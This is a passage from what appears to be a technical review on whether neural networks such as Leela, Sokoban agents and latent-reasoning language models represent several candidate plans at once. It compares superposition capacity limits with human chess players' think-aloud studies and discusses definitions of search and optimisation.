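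The researchers' results make this a serious possibility. On short paths, the activations for the prompt contained more information about the second intermediate node the model later wrote than about the first. The researchers suggest that the model may work backward from the goal, like the tree-searching transformer that Brinkmann and colleagues studied. On a graph with two correct paths, the first step backward would reach both nodes 8 and 13, whichever path the model chooses.

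The model's choice could also reveal something about the path it didn't take. Suppose the model always takes the correct path whose first node has the lower number. If it represents only 1, 11, 8, 2, its activations still imply that the first node of the other correct path is above 11, but they imply nothing similar about the decoy. This is a version of the problem that Sion encountered, where a probe could predict an unchosen path from the chosen one. Nobody has reported that these models have such a preference, but if they did, disjoint paths and a decoy would not prevent this problem.

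Ustaomeroglu and colleagues do not report two further controls that would help. Applying the same compression to the prompt itself would show how much of the ratio is present before the model computes anything. Applying it to an untrained network would show how much comes from the architecture. If either gave a ratio close to 7 on short paths, the result would be little evidence of planning. However, neither control would rule out the possibility that the model only marks the neighbors of the goal, since it would have learned to do so in training.

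That would take an intervention on the unused path, which the study doesn't include. A researcher could patch the activations that represent the connection between 17 and 13 with activations from a run on a graph without that connection. This should lower the probability of starting with 17 if the model had worked out the whole path, but not if it had only marked 13 as a neighbor of the goal. The researcher would also have to compare 17 with the decoy's first node, 23, to check that the patch hadn't simply disturbed the model.

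The averaging problem also applies to the ratios. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues note that their method describes a whole set of prompts and can't be applied to a single one, so it can't show how often the model represents both paths.

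## How many candidates one set of activations can hold

Claude 3.5 Haiku held two candidate rhymes and the Sokoban agent's state held two candidate routes, but these examples don't show how many more candidates either network's activations could have held.

Leela stores 768 numbers per square, but there are 64 × 64 = 4,096 possible combinations of source and target square. If every possible move needed its own number, one square's numbers could represent at most 768 moves. Networks can get around this limit through superposition, storing more features than there are dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues showed that very small "toy" networks learn to do this when only a few features are active at a time.

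### Interference

Suppose each of the 4,096 moves has a random direction in the activations, represented by a vector of 768 numbers scaled to length 1. The network stores several moves by adding their vectors. To check whether a move is in the sum, it takes the dot product of the sum and that move's vector.

A stored move adds 1 to its own readout. Every other stored move adds interference, a small random number that can be positive or negative and is typically about 1/√768, or 0.036, in size. These numbers partly cancel, so with k stored moves in d dimensions their total is typically about √(k/d), which is 0.12 for 11 moves in 768 dimensions.

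An error of 0.12 would rarely matter for one move, but the network has to get all 4,096 readouts right. The largest of M random errors is about √(2 ln M) times the typical one, which is 4.08 times for M = 4,096. If the network counts a move as stored when its readout exceeds 0.5, the largest error has to stay below 0.5:

√(k/d) · √(2 ln M) < 0.5, or k < d / (8 ln M).

With width d = 768 and M = 4,096 items to distinguish, the limit is 11.5, so one vector can hold about 11 moves. The table shows how the limit changes with d and M.

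| Numbers in the vector | Items to tell apart | Items that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 768 (Leela, one square) | 64 target squares | 23 |
| 768 (Leela, one square) | 4,096 moves | 11 |
| 1,024 (BT4, one square) | 4,096 moves | 15 |
| 768 (GPT-2, one word) | about 50,000 words | 8 |

The limit is soft, and errors become more common as more moves are stored. With 11 stored moves, at least one unstored move crosses the threshold in about 6% of positions. With 20, the network would judge 99.9% of individual moves correctly, but about four wrong moves per position would cross the threshold, and 98% of positions would have at least one. *The Ball and the Box* (2026), a theoretical paper on superposition, warns about this gap between average and worst-case errors, giving the example of a layer that fails on most inputs even though its expected share of errors is below 10⁻²¹. It also notes that the required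 width is proportional to k log M, as in the formula above, for reading a random code with a threshold, and that other schemes can behave differently.

The calculation makes several assumptions that matter for rival moves:

- The directions are random. Training can find better ones. The 64 target squares, for example, would fit into 768 dimensions at right angles to each other, with no interference at all.
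- All moves have the same strength. A rival stored at half the strength of the favorite has a readout of about 0.5, right at the threshold, so weaker candidates are the first to get lost.
- The vector contains nothing else. Interference depends on everything in the vector, including information about pieces and threats. If the moves make up only a tenth of its squared length, the limit falls from 11 moves to one, unless the network keeps the other information in separate directions.
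- All moves share one vector. Leela has 64 squares, so if it spread the moves evenly, it could store about 700, far more than the 30 or so legal moves in a typical position.

A plain list of candidate moves is therefore unlikely to strain Leela's memory.

### Which move belongs to which line

Lines are harder to store than moves. Suppose White has a queen on d1 with open lines and the network has worked out two plans. In one, the queen goes to d4 and then to g7. In the other, it goes to g4 and then to d7. Call the first and third moves of these lines a1, a3, b1 and b3. If the network adds up their vectors, the result is the same as for a different pair of plans:

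(a1 + a3) + (b1 + b3) = (a1 + b3) + (b1 + a3).

The second pair is queen to d4 then d7, and queen to g4 then g7. All four plans are legal, since the queen can reach both d7 and g7 from either square. The vector contains two first moves and two third moves, but it doesn't record which third move justifies which first move. With five lines of this kind, the same sum fits 120 pairings, however little interference there is. Earlier sections used the term "binding" for recording the pairing.

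Sometimes the network doesn't need to record the pairing, as in the rook position, where the rules of movement allow only one. But a network that relied on those rules would fail in the queen example. The Sokoban agent's direction channels have the same weakness when two routes cross.

### Ways to keep lines apart

A network can give each line its own vector. In the tree-searching transformer that Brinkmann and colleagues studied, each register token holds one path. In Leela, the activations on d4 could hold the continuation g7 and those on g4 the continuation d7. This takes one position per line, plus the attention heads and layers needed to move the information there. Leela already has a position for each square, so it needs little extra capacity unless two candidates share a target square. If a rook and a knight can both capture on e7, their continuations end up in the same vector.

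A network could also label each move with its line, using what are called role vectors. Simply adding the labels doesn't help, because the sum then contains the same four moves and the same labels however the moves are paired. The label has to transform the move's vector. For example, one matrix R_A could rotate all the moves of line A, and another matrix R_B those of line B:

R_A(a1 + a3) + R_B(b1 + b3).

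To read line A, a later layer undoes the first rotation, which leaves the moves of line B looking like random noise. This takes no additional dimensions, but each move now needs a separate direction for every role, so the readout has more directions to tell apart. Four lines of two moves require eight roles and 32,768 directions. The limit for one vector then falls from 11 moves to 9, which is enough for these eight moves but not for a fifth line. If the lines also include the opponent's reply, three lines fit. The extra computation may be a bigger problem, since every layer that uses a move has to undo the right rotation first.

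A tensor product binds two moves by multiplying every number in one move's vector by every number in the other's. This gives a table for each line, and the network adds the tables together. Multiplying the sum by a1 returns a3, the move bound to it, with some interference if a1 overlaps with b1 from the other line. For vectors of 768 numbers, the table has 589,824 entries. For the table to fit into 768 numbers, each move's vector could have only 27 numbers in lines of two moves, and only nine in lines of three. With 64 target squares represented in nine dimensions, the overlap between two of their vectors would typically be about a third.

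Attention can record pairs without storing them in the activations. A head in Leela has a weight for every pair of squares, so it could link d4 with g7 and g4 with d7. L12H12 does something similar for some rival lines. But the weights exist only while the head is running, so a later layer that needs the pairing has to compute it again. If the rules of movement allow both g7 and d7 as partners for d4, the head can link d4 with g7 rather than d7 only by using information already on those squares. A head links only two squares at a time, so longer lines take several heads or layers.

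Zhu and colleagues' theoretical construction, described earlier, combines two of these methods. The prompt lists each connection of the graph as a source node, a target node and a marker. The first layer copies the source into one part of the marker's vector and the target into another, so each connection has its own position and each end has its own role. The vector that the network passes to itself doesn't need to bind the nodes, because the network can look up the connections in the prompt at every step. A chess network can't do this, because its input doesn't contain the moves that would follow a candidate.

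### Limits on memory and computation

*Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (Frady and Kleyko, 2017) analyzes networks that store a set or sequence of symbols in one vector. In the recurrent version, the network rotates its state at every step and then adds the next symbol. A symbol from three steps ago has been rotated three times, so its position in the sequence acts as its role. Frady and Kleyko found that such networks can hold about half a bit per neuron.

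For 768 numbers, that would be 384 bits. Specifying one of 4,096 moves takes 12 bits, so the activations could hold at most about 32 moves in order, or ten lines of three moves. The threshold readout above reaches about a third of that. Both figures cover only storage, and a network that compares lines also has to compute with the stored moves.

The AND operation outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. A feature for "queen to d4 and then to g7" is an AND of two simpler features, so this operation can also bind moves. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) constructed a one-layer network that computes the AND of every pair among m features with only about m^(2/3) neurons, up to logarithmic factors. They also showed that, with added layers that correct errors, a deep network with d neurons per layer can imitate a sparse circuit about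 d^1.5 wide. For d = 768, that is roughly 21,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that, for a broad class of problems including pairwise logical operations, a network with n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. Computing m features also takes at least on the order of m log m parameters. Adler and Shavit's construction for pairwise AND comes close to both limits. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes the gap between their result and that of Hänni and colleagues to the step after each operation. The construction by Hänni and colleagues keeps approximate values and corrects them, while Adler and Shavit's uses a threshold to turn each value into a yes or no.

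Within these limits, Leela could have a feature for each of the 4,096 pairs of target squares. A separate feature for every pair of complete moves would require almost 17 million features. By Adler and Shavit's formula, that takes something like 17,000 neurons, again ignoring constants, which is more than 20 times the width of the activations at one square. So a network this size can't have a separate feature for every two-move line at every square, although it could have them for common patterns.

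These results count the features a network can compute across all inputs, not how many can be active on one input. The constructions depend on few features being active at once. *The Ball and the Box* adds that several mechanisms could explain a width far below the number of features, so counting dimensions doesn't show that a trained network computes in superposition.

### Coconut

Language models that reason in vectors instead of words are the most direct test of whether trained networks put several candidates into one vector. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". A model that reasons in text has to pick a word at each step, which discards the other options. A Coconut model instead receives its own last activation vector, called a thought,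 as the next input, like the path-finding network of Zhu and colleagues. The model first learns to write out its reasoning. The researchers then replace the written steps with thoughts, one step at a time, until only the answer remains in words.

They tested this on ProsQA, a set of puzzles they built to require planning. Each puzzle is a list of statements such as "every dax is a wug", followed by a question about which of two categories someone belongs to. The statements form a graph with many dead ends, and the solution takes up to six steps. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, solved 77.5% of the puzzles with written reasoning and 97.0% with Coconut.

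To see what the thoughts contained, Hao and colleagues stopped the model after one or more thoughts, made it continue in words and recorded the probability of each possible next concept. In one puzzle, Alex belonged to four categories. After one thought, the model gave the highest probability, 33%, to one of them, "lempus". After two, it gave 87% to "rorpus", which follows from "grimpus", another of the four. Across the test set, the probabilities were spread over several concepts after the first thought and more concentrated after the second. They interpret this as a breadth-first search, which follows all branches one step at a time and gradually eliminates the bad ones.

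A spread over four categories, like the 60% and 35% in the rook position, shows only that the model scored them. The jump from "lempus" to "rorpus" could mean that the first thought kept "grimpus" available, or that the model reread the statements in the prompt, which it can do at every step.

The experiments by Hao and colleagues also include controls that make the search interpretation less likely for ProsQA:

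| Version of GPT-2 | ProsQA | GSM8k (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 77.5% | 42.9% |
| Coconut | 97.0% | 34.1% |
| Same training schedule, fixed pause tokens instead of thoughts | 96.6% | 24.1% |
| Same training schedule, no thoughts | 95.5% | 21.6% |

A pause token is the same in every puzzle, so it can't carry candidates from one step to the next. The model did almost as well with pause tokens as with thoughts, which suggests that most of the gain on ProsQA comes from gradually removing the written steps. The model may still hold several candidates inside its layers, but the thoughts aren't needed to carry them. The thoughts helped more on the mathematics problems.

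### A whole search frontier in one vector

Zhu and colleagues prove that one thought can hold all the nodes reached so far, so the network needs only as many thoughts as the length of the graph's longest shortest path. The best known method for the same task with a fixed number of layers and written reasoning needs on the order of n² steps for n nodes. After each thought, the feed-forward part of Zhu and colleagues' network deletes nodes whose weight is below a threshold and gives the remaining ones equal weight.

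The proof assumes that the vectors for all the words in the vocabulary are at right angles, so the width has to grow with the vocabulary. "Superposition" here means only that one vector contains several nodes, which don't interfere with each other because of the right angles. A vector that could hold any set of Leela's 4,096 moves in this way would need at least 4,096 numbers, more than five times as many as Leela's vector for a square has. Zhu and colleagues note that nearly perpendicular directions would need fewer numbers, but they would interfere with each other.

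In the experiments, a two-layer network trained from scratch with continuous thoughts solved nearly all ProsQA problems that take three or four steps. With written reasoning, the same network solved about 75%, and a 12-layer version solved 83%. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) extends the theory to training. It analyzes a simplified two-layer transformer and finds that the strength of the local search step first grows and then stays bounded.

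### Whether trained models use their thoughts this way

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) tested the claim in *The Illusion of Superposition?* on pretrained models that had learned to use thoughts and on models trained with thoughts from the start. The two behaved very differently.

They repeated the Coconut training with GPT-2 and three other pretrained models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, then removed the thoughts. Accuracy on ProsQA fell by at most one percentage point, and for GPT-2 it stayed at 99.0%. When they read the thoughts out as words, the final answer dominated from the first step, whereas in models that wrote out their reasoning, the correct next step dominated until the answer took over at the end. They conclude that the pretrained models find the answer in a single pass and then copy it from thought to thought. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*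 (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the original example. After the second thought, the Coconut model already ranks its final answer highest, so the narrowing looks more like early commitment than a search that eliminates branches.

Models with 2 to 12 layers trained from scratch depended on their thoughts, solving 91% to 96% of a simplified version of ProsQA with them but only 14% to 53% without them. Each question has two possible answers, so 14% is far worse than guessing. Removing the thoughts probably disrupted the models in other ways besides withholding information. The stronger evidence is that the thoughts encoded both the correct next step and other possible ones.

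Accuracy in these models depended more on the width of the vectors than on the number of layers, as one would expect if a thought has to hold many nodes at once. Interference between overlapping directions could explain this, but width could matter even without it. The construction by Zhu and colleagues needs three spaces for each of the 40 tokens in the vocabulary, plus space for positions, so without overlap it would need vectors of well over 120 numbers.

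Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also tested Soft Thinking, a method that requires no training. Instead of one word, the model receives a mixture of likely next words, weighted by their probabilities. In QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, the activations were almost the same as when the model received only the most likely word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996. They conclude that the model quickly reduces the mixture to a single word. But the mixtures were already close to single words, with an average entropy of 0.18 nats, about that of a 96% to 4% split between two words. The similarity is therefore weak evidence about what the model would do with an even mixture.

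Other work is more favorable to the search interpretation. *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) presents a different training method that shortens the reasoning by a factor of 2.7 to 5.5 on six mathematics benchmarks. It concludes from its own analysis that the vectors combine several reasoning chains rather than compressing one. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) found that Coconut's reasoning pattern collapsed when the trained model was run, and had to fix this before testing for a search. It then had the model continue in words 100 times from each thought and measured how varied the next steps and answers were. A search would require varied continuations but, as with sampled sentences, they would not show that the thought had contained any of them in full.

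The only test in chess is small. Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, trained a 14-billion-parameter language model to produce a few thought vectors before choosing a chess move. When he replaced these vectors with one fixed vector, or added noise to them, the model played legal moves about as often as before. Removing them made the model slightly worse. Replacing them with zeros cut the share of legal moves to 9%, but a vector of zeros is unlike anything the model saw in training. The model seems not to use the content of its thought vectors, so they are unlikely to contain lines of play. It is also a very weak player, with only 61% of its moves legal, so the result is weak evidence about networks like Leela.

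### How many words a language model holds at once

The most direct measurements come from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026). Global workspace theory holds that the brain makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once, and Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. For each word in the vocabulary, they computed the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to say that word now or later, averaged over a thousand texts. They then described the activations at each position as a combination of a few of these directions.

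In the middle layers, about 25 directions were active at a typical position, and they accounted for less than 10% of the variation in the activations. Several directions often describe one idea, so 25 active directions don't mean 25 separate ideas. For example, after the model had read only "shark", the active directions included ones for "whale", "fish" and "ocean".

The researchers gave the model lists of 80 words and checked at each comma how many of them were among the 25 highest-ranked words. When the words were unrelated, about six of those already read appeared in at least one of the middle layers, and this number stayed flat as the list grew. Only one or two were present in a single layer. When the words belonged to one category, such as animals, almost the whole list was present within the first few words, including words the model had not read yet. The model was apparently representing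 the category rather than remembering the list.

One or two words per layer is far below the limit of eight in the table above, but interference could still explain the low count, because other information takes up most of the vector. The method also finds only concepts that are single tokens, and the researchers note that much of the model's routine processing happens outside these directions. It would therefore miss a rival plan in some other format.

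The same work includes a better test of mixtures than Soft Thinking offers. Gurnee and colleagues blended the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions and put the blend at the end of sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In early layers, the activations reflected the proportions. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they were close to those for one country or the other, with a sharp switch between them. For evenly balanced blends, the model settled on one country in some sentences and on the other in the rest, so an average over sentences would have suggested that it held both. The result shows that a model can reduce a mixture to one option well before the output, although the options here were two readings of one word, not two plans.

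A choice between actions gave a similar result. The model read about its past choices between A and B and whether the last outcome had made it happy or sad, then had to repeat or switch its choice. The prompt named both strategies, but only the appropriate one was strongly active in the middle layers. Swapping the directions for the two strategies reversed the model's choice. In this simple case, there was no sign that the model held the rejected option alongside the chosen one.

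How many contents fit also depends on what the model has to do with them. The researchers told the model to copy a sentence while thinking about two things. With two simple concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, when one was active at a word, the other was too in 46% of cases, close to the 53% in a control that measured the second concept in a separate prompt. With one concept and the result of a calculation, 3² − 2, the figure was 9%, compared with 29% in the control. A chess line is more like the calculation, because each move depends on the one before it. If the same limit applies, a language model that worked out two lines would probably do so at different positions or in different layers.

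## How many candidate moves human chess players consider

Human chess players, unlike Leela, can say which moves they are considering. Psychologists began collecting such reports in the 1930s. Researchers can use them to estimate how many candidate moves players examine, in what order, how often they return to a move, and how far ahead they analyze it.

### De Groot's think-aloud studies

Between 1938 and 1943, Adriaan de Groot, a psychology student in Amsterdam and international chess player, showed players a position from a real game and asked them to choose a move as they would in a tournament. They had to think aloud and name every move precisely, because the experimenter had no tape recorder and wrote everything down. De Groot published the results in Dutch in 1946, and an English translation appeared in 1965. Its second edition is *Thought and Choice in Chess* (de Groot, 1978).

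His players ranged from amateurs to the world champions Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe. According to Chess Life (2018), he recruited five of the eight players at a 1938 tournament for the world's best, and collected some of his data on the ship that took European masters to the 1939 team championship in Buenos Aires.

On average, the players thought for about 15 minutes and examined only four to five different first moves. In the position that de Groot used most, White had 56 legal moves. The 19 players who tried it together examined 22 of these moves, about five each. The per-player counts leave out moves that a player named while getting to know the position but never analyzed.

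On this position, he compared five grandmasters with five experts, who are strong tournament players below master level:

| Average per player | Grandmasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking time | 9.6 minutes | 12.8 minutes |
| Different first moves examined | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Moves mentioned, for both sides | 35.0 | 30.8 |
| Longest line, in moves by either side | 6.8 | 6.6 |

Four of the grandmasters chose a move that would almost certainly have won, but none of the five experts did. Because the two groups did such similar amounts of analysis, de Groot attributed the difference to experience, which lets a grandmaster see what matters in a position and analyze the right moves.

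Groups of five could easily hide real differences. In *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, Gobet (1998) gave the same position to 48 Swiss players, 12 at each of four levels of the Elo rating scale:

| Level | First moves examined | Positions looked at | Average depth | Immediate returns | Later returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masters (2200 to 2450) | 3.2 | 58.0 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| Experts (2000 to 2200) | 4.8 | 58.3 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 2.1 |
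| Class A (1800 to 2000) | 6.5 | 56.8 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Class B (1600 to 1800) | 4.8 | 33.9 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

Depth again counts each side's move separately. An immediate return means the player analyzes the same first move twice in a row, and a later return means she comes back to it after looking at another first move.

The masters examined about half as many first moves as the class A players and followed them further, although both groups looked at about the same number of positions. The evidence is modest. The difference in first moves was reliable only between masters and class A players, and the difference in depth only between masters and class B players. All the data also come from one position, which Gobet suspects was rather easy for masters.

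### Progressive deepening

In a typical protocol (the transcript of such a session), the player began a new piece of analysis about nine times. These starts covered only four to five different first moves, so about half of them began with a move the player had already examined. In 63% of de Groot's 46 protocols, the player returned at least once to a move after analyzing a different one.

Grandmaster Savielly Tartakower analyzed four candidate moves in a difficult position. He considered a rook move five times, with other moves in between, but didn't play it. He returned three times to the pawn move he played.

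De Groot called this pattern progressive deepening, because later visits to a move usually go further than earlier ones. In the longer protocols he distinguished four phases: getting an overview, trying out a few short lines, investigating the serious ones more deeply, and checking the favorite against the rest. One master considered the same rook move in all four phases. He looked briefly at a pawn advance and a bishop move in the second phase and followed them several moves deep in the third.

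De Groot thought that returning to earlier moves saved effort. A quick look isn't enough to reject a move for good, so a player sets it aside and comes back only if she finds nothing better, notices a mistake in her analysis, or has a new idea. Indecision or poor memory doesn't seem to explain the habit, because weak players would then return most often, and they didn't. One of the weakest spent 28 minutes on the position with 56 legal moves and examined nine first moves without going back to an earlier one.

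### Kotov's rule

In his training manual *Think Like a Grandmaster*, the Soviet grandmaster Alexander Kotov advised players to list all the candidate moves first and then analyze each one once, without going back. He wanted to stop players from switching back and forth between lines until they ran short of time.

Exeter Chess Club's *Chess and Psychology*, a page for club players who feel guilty about ignoring Kotov's rule, objects that Kotov was already a strong player when he adopted the method, that not all strong players use it, and that it suits mainly tactical positions. The page also asks whether the strong players who ignore the rule would be stronger if they followed it. De Groot's data can't answer that, because they show that good players break the rule, while Kotov was giving advice about what they should do.

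A more basic difficulty with Kotov's rule is that analysis produces new candidates. Gobet prints the protocol of an expert who, while considering a pawn advance, noticed that the pawn was under attack. This gave him his next candidate, a knight move to defend it. He couldn't have listed the knight move for that reason before he began to analyze. Analysis can also change how a player judges an earlier line, since a flaw in the first candidate may become acceptable if the second turns out badly. Leela's tree search doesn't follow Kotov's rule either, because it returns to any move whose score has become the highest.

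The Swiss masters give some support to Kotov's advice, since they mostly stayed with one move, averaging 4.9 immediate returns and only 1.1 later ones. But their position has a clear best move, and de Groot also found fewer later returns there than in his other positions. In Tartakower's position, where calculation could not settle the choice of move, later returns were about twice as common as on average. So how closely a strong player follows Kotov's rule seems to depend on the position.

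### Where the first candidates come from

If strong players examine only three to five of several dozen legal moves, they must have some way of selecting them. Klein, Wolf and colleagues (1995), in *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess*, had players think aloud and rated the first move each one considered. These moves were much better than random legal moves. This fits the idea that skilled people can recognize a workable option without generating a long list. Gobet cites similar evidence that strict time limits do little harm to masters' play in speed chess and in exhibitions where one master plays many opponents.

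Recognition can also stop a player from finding a better move. Bilalić et al. (2008) gave players positions with a familiar solution and a better, less familiar one. Many strong players found the familiar solution and missed the better one, though they could find the better one when the familiar one was unavailable. The effect was weaker in the strongest players. Gobet describes a related finding by Pertti Saariluoma that masters who could force checkmate in two ways usually chose the familiar sequence, even though it took more moves.

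The familiar solution affected what else the players considered, so a player who has one good candidate may never generate a second. Bush and colleagues conjecture that the Sokoban agent they studied stops looking for other routes once a box has a complete one, which may be a similar effect.

### Depth

The Swiss players searched about 0.6 moves deeper for every 200 rating points, close to the 0.5 that Neil Charness found in 1981 with weaker players. The trend may not hold for the strongest players. In Saariluoma's tactical positions, which Gobet also reports, players rated around 2200 looked at 52 positions on average, while an international master and a grandmaster looked at 23 and searched less deeply.

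The choice of positions may explain much of this. Campitelli and Gobet (2004), in *Adaptive expert decision making*, used complex positions and found that stronger players searched much deeper and faster and looked at more positions. Some values for strong masters were ten times as high as in earlier studies. Campitelli and Gobet conclude that those studies greatly underestimated how much experts can search, and that experts switch between extensive search and quick recognition depending on the task.

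Connors, Burns and Campitelli, in *Expertise in complex decision making*, repeated de Groot's experiment with two positions and 22 players, half of them grandmasters or international masters. The stronger half searched faster than the weaker half, and both groups searched much faster than players in earlier studies. Even so, the results supported de Groot's overall conclusions.

In 2023, van Opheusden and colleagues measured how far ahead people search without relying on what players said. People played a version of four-in-a-row on a 4 by 9 board, and the researchers adjusted a search program to match their moves as closely as possible. The best-fitting program searched deeper for stronger players. It also predicted how long players took and where they looked, which makes it a more believable description of their thinking. The depth is still inferred from the program, and another kind of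 program might give a different depth.

### What speech and gaze leave out

A person can say only one move at a time, so a player who held two lines in mind at once would still report them one after the other. Think-aloud data therefore can't distinguish players who consider lines in parallel from those who work them out in turn.

Think-aloud protocols can miss candidate moves. De Groot warned that a protocol is fairly reliable evidence that a player had the thoughts it contains, but not that he had no others. Some steps never become conscious, some pass too quickly for speech or don't fit into words, and players sometimes suppress an idea when they notice that it is wrong. Alekhine gave little more than a summary and mentioned 20 moves, while another grandmaster mentioned 76 in the same position. Some of that difference may come from how much each man said rather than how many moves he considered.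 Thinking aloud also made players organize their thoughts more explicitly than usual, so the orderly sequence in the protocols may partly result from the instructions.

Eye-tracking doesn't depend on what players choose to say. In a study by Gobet and de Groot, masters and novices looked at a position for five seconds. The masters looked at the important squares more often than the novices did, although players' reports afterwards indicated that they had hardly searched. The masters' knowledge apparently guides their gaze before they start calculating.

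Eye movements can also show that players are searching less widely than they say. In another study from 2008, Bilalić and his colleagues tracked the eyes of players who had found the familiar solution. The players said they were looking for a better one, but they kept looking at squares that belonged to the solution they already had.

But the eyes also look at one place at a time, so a sequence of fixations doesn't show what else the player is holding in memory. Fixations have a binding problem too. If a player looks at a8 in the rook position, she may be thinking about the check after the knight capture or making sure that no black piece guards the square.

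### A benchmark for networks

Human data provide four quantities to compare with a network:

| Quantity | People | Matching measurement on a network | Measured so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of candidates | 3 to 7 first moves per position | First moves whose continuation is present in the same position | Not in chess |
| Order | The last move analyzed is usually the one played | Layer or tick at which each continuation appears | For first moves in Leela and for routes in a few Sokoban levels |
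| Revisits | About four per protocol | Continuations that fade and then reappear | No |
| Depth per candidate | 3 to 5 moves on average, 6 to 9 in the longest line | Furthest future move that the network uses, for each candidate | To the seventh move in Leela's best line and the third in a rival line |

A network's output probabilities are the wrong measure of how many candidates it considers, because a human player's count includes only the moves she analyzed. Moves that players named but dropped without analysis are closer to the first moves that a network scores. Probes would undercount candidates if their labels came only from the chosen move. Cruz's averages over puzzles don't give a count for any one position.

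In about 85% of de Groot's protocols, the last move the player analyzed was the one they played. Sandmann and colleagues' layer-by-layer readouts of Leela show the order in which first moves become the top choice, but a move can rank first without any analysis of what follows. Researchers have followed whole routes from tick to tick in Sokoban agents, but only in selected levels.

Revisits are hardest to find in Leela because each layer adds to the activations, so a continuation may never fade enough to reappear. In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice on g3, that move loses first place and regains it twice, but these are changes in the score of a first move, not returns to a continuation. A recurrent agent is a better place to look because it can overwrite its state over many ticks. Counting revisits there would require a rule for when a route has disappeared, much as de Groot needed one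 for when a fresh start begins.

Leela's limit of about seven moves falls between the Swiss masters' average depth of 5.0 and the 9.1 moves of their longest lines. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because the masters' average covers every line they examined, including bad ones, while Cruz followed puzzle solutions chosen for their length. He also traced rival lines only to the third move, since he required solutions of exactly that length.

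The comparison also depends on how long the human player thinks. One forward pass is more like a master's first glance, when players search very little, than 15 minutes of thought. Leela's tree search is a better match for the long protocols, and its visit counts record how many moves it tries and how often it returns to each.

Transcripts of players thinking aloud could also supply labels for rejected lines, since players analyze tempting mistakes that an engine's list leaves out and say what they expect to follow. A researcher could collect the lines players named in a few hundred positions and test whether Leela's activations contain the same continuations.

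## Whether one represented line counts as search

De Groot's chess players analyzed one line at a time, and nobody doubts that they were searching. A network whose activations contain a single line is harder to classify. The argument that such a network doesn't search is short:

1. Searching means comparing at least two options.
2. The network represents only one line.
3. Therefore, the network does not search.

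The argument works only if "only one line" covers the whole forward pass, because a network that works out lines one after another can compare the two captures even if no single layer contains both. The argument also assumes that an option has to be a line, but a first move with a score is an option too.

### What the definitions require

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The definition doesn't specify how many options the system must hold at a time, but one of their examples suggests that one is enough. They count learning algorithms as optimisers because these search through the possible settings of a network's weights. Gradient descent, the usual algorithm for training networks, keeps one complete setting and repeatedly shifts each weight a little in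 the direction that reduces the error, without building a second setting for comparison.

The explicit objective is the harder condition for Leela to meet. Jenner writes in his post that any search in Leela would be specific to chess, would probably involve many rules of thumb, and could work without representing the aim of winning. If so, Leela could compare ten lines in detail and still not be an optimiser in this sense.

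Jenner and colleagues set no condition on the objective but a stricter one on the options. They reserve "search" for comparing several lines of play and call the use of a single line "look-ahead". Jenner told Filan that his team would have liked to find a clear search tree but had to settle for something broader. He also said they based their definition mainly on what they could show the network doing, without working through which kinds of internal planning would be dangerous.

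Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. Earlier definitions in reinforcement learning also required an explicit model of the environment, like the one MuZero searches with. Bush and colleagues dropped that condition because their agent has no such model, and they accept any method of predicting consequences. They also accept improving a bad plan as evidence of evaluation, so an agent that keeps correcting a single plan would count as planning.

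Other writers use "search" more loosely. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) describes a chess network trained directly to look ahead without a handcrafted search algorithm or separate value network. In Jenner and colleagues' terms, that network does look-ahead, but showing that it searches would require more evidence.

Abram Demski objects to the definition by Hubinger and colleagues for a different reason. In *Selection vs Control*, he argues that it covers selection processes but not control processes, and he doesn't want to restrict the word "optimization" to either. *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* explains that selectors, in Demski's sense, directly create and compare options. A thermostat, a simple example of control, turns on the heating when the room is cold without trying out alternatives. A network could likewise play strong moves that all serve the same end without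 generating a second option, so showing that it doesn't search wouldn't rule out a consistent aim in its behavior.

### Searching with one line in memory

Depth-first search, a standard method in computer science, follows one path to its end before it starts another. In the rook position, suppose a program considers two replies to each capture, the pawn moves h6 and g6, and then estimates White's chances from 0 to 1.

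| Step | Line being examined | Estimate | Kept from earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bishop capture, h6 | 0.80 | Nothing |
| 2 | Bishop capture, g6 | 0.75 | Bishop capture is worth at most 0.80 |
| 3 | Knight capture, h6 | 0.70 | Bishop capture is worth 0.75 |

Black will choose the reply that is worse for White, so the bishop capture is worth 0.75. Step 3 shows that the knight capture is worth at most 0.70, so the program rejects it without examining g6. The program has compared two captures without ever holding more than one line and one number. A probe applied at step 3 would find only the knight line, which the program is about to reject.

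Hill-climbing starts from one complete candidate, changes part of it and keeps the change if the result scores higher. A program that plans a box's route in Sokoban this way could replace one stretch of the route at a time and would never have to store two full routes.

Some searches don't compare options with each other. A maze-solving program can follow one corridor, back up when it hits a wall, try the next corridor and stop at the exit. It tests only whether each path leads out, and most computer scientists would call this search. Requiring a search to compare at least two options is therefore too strong. A more defensible requirement is that the system would have tried something else if its first option had failed.

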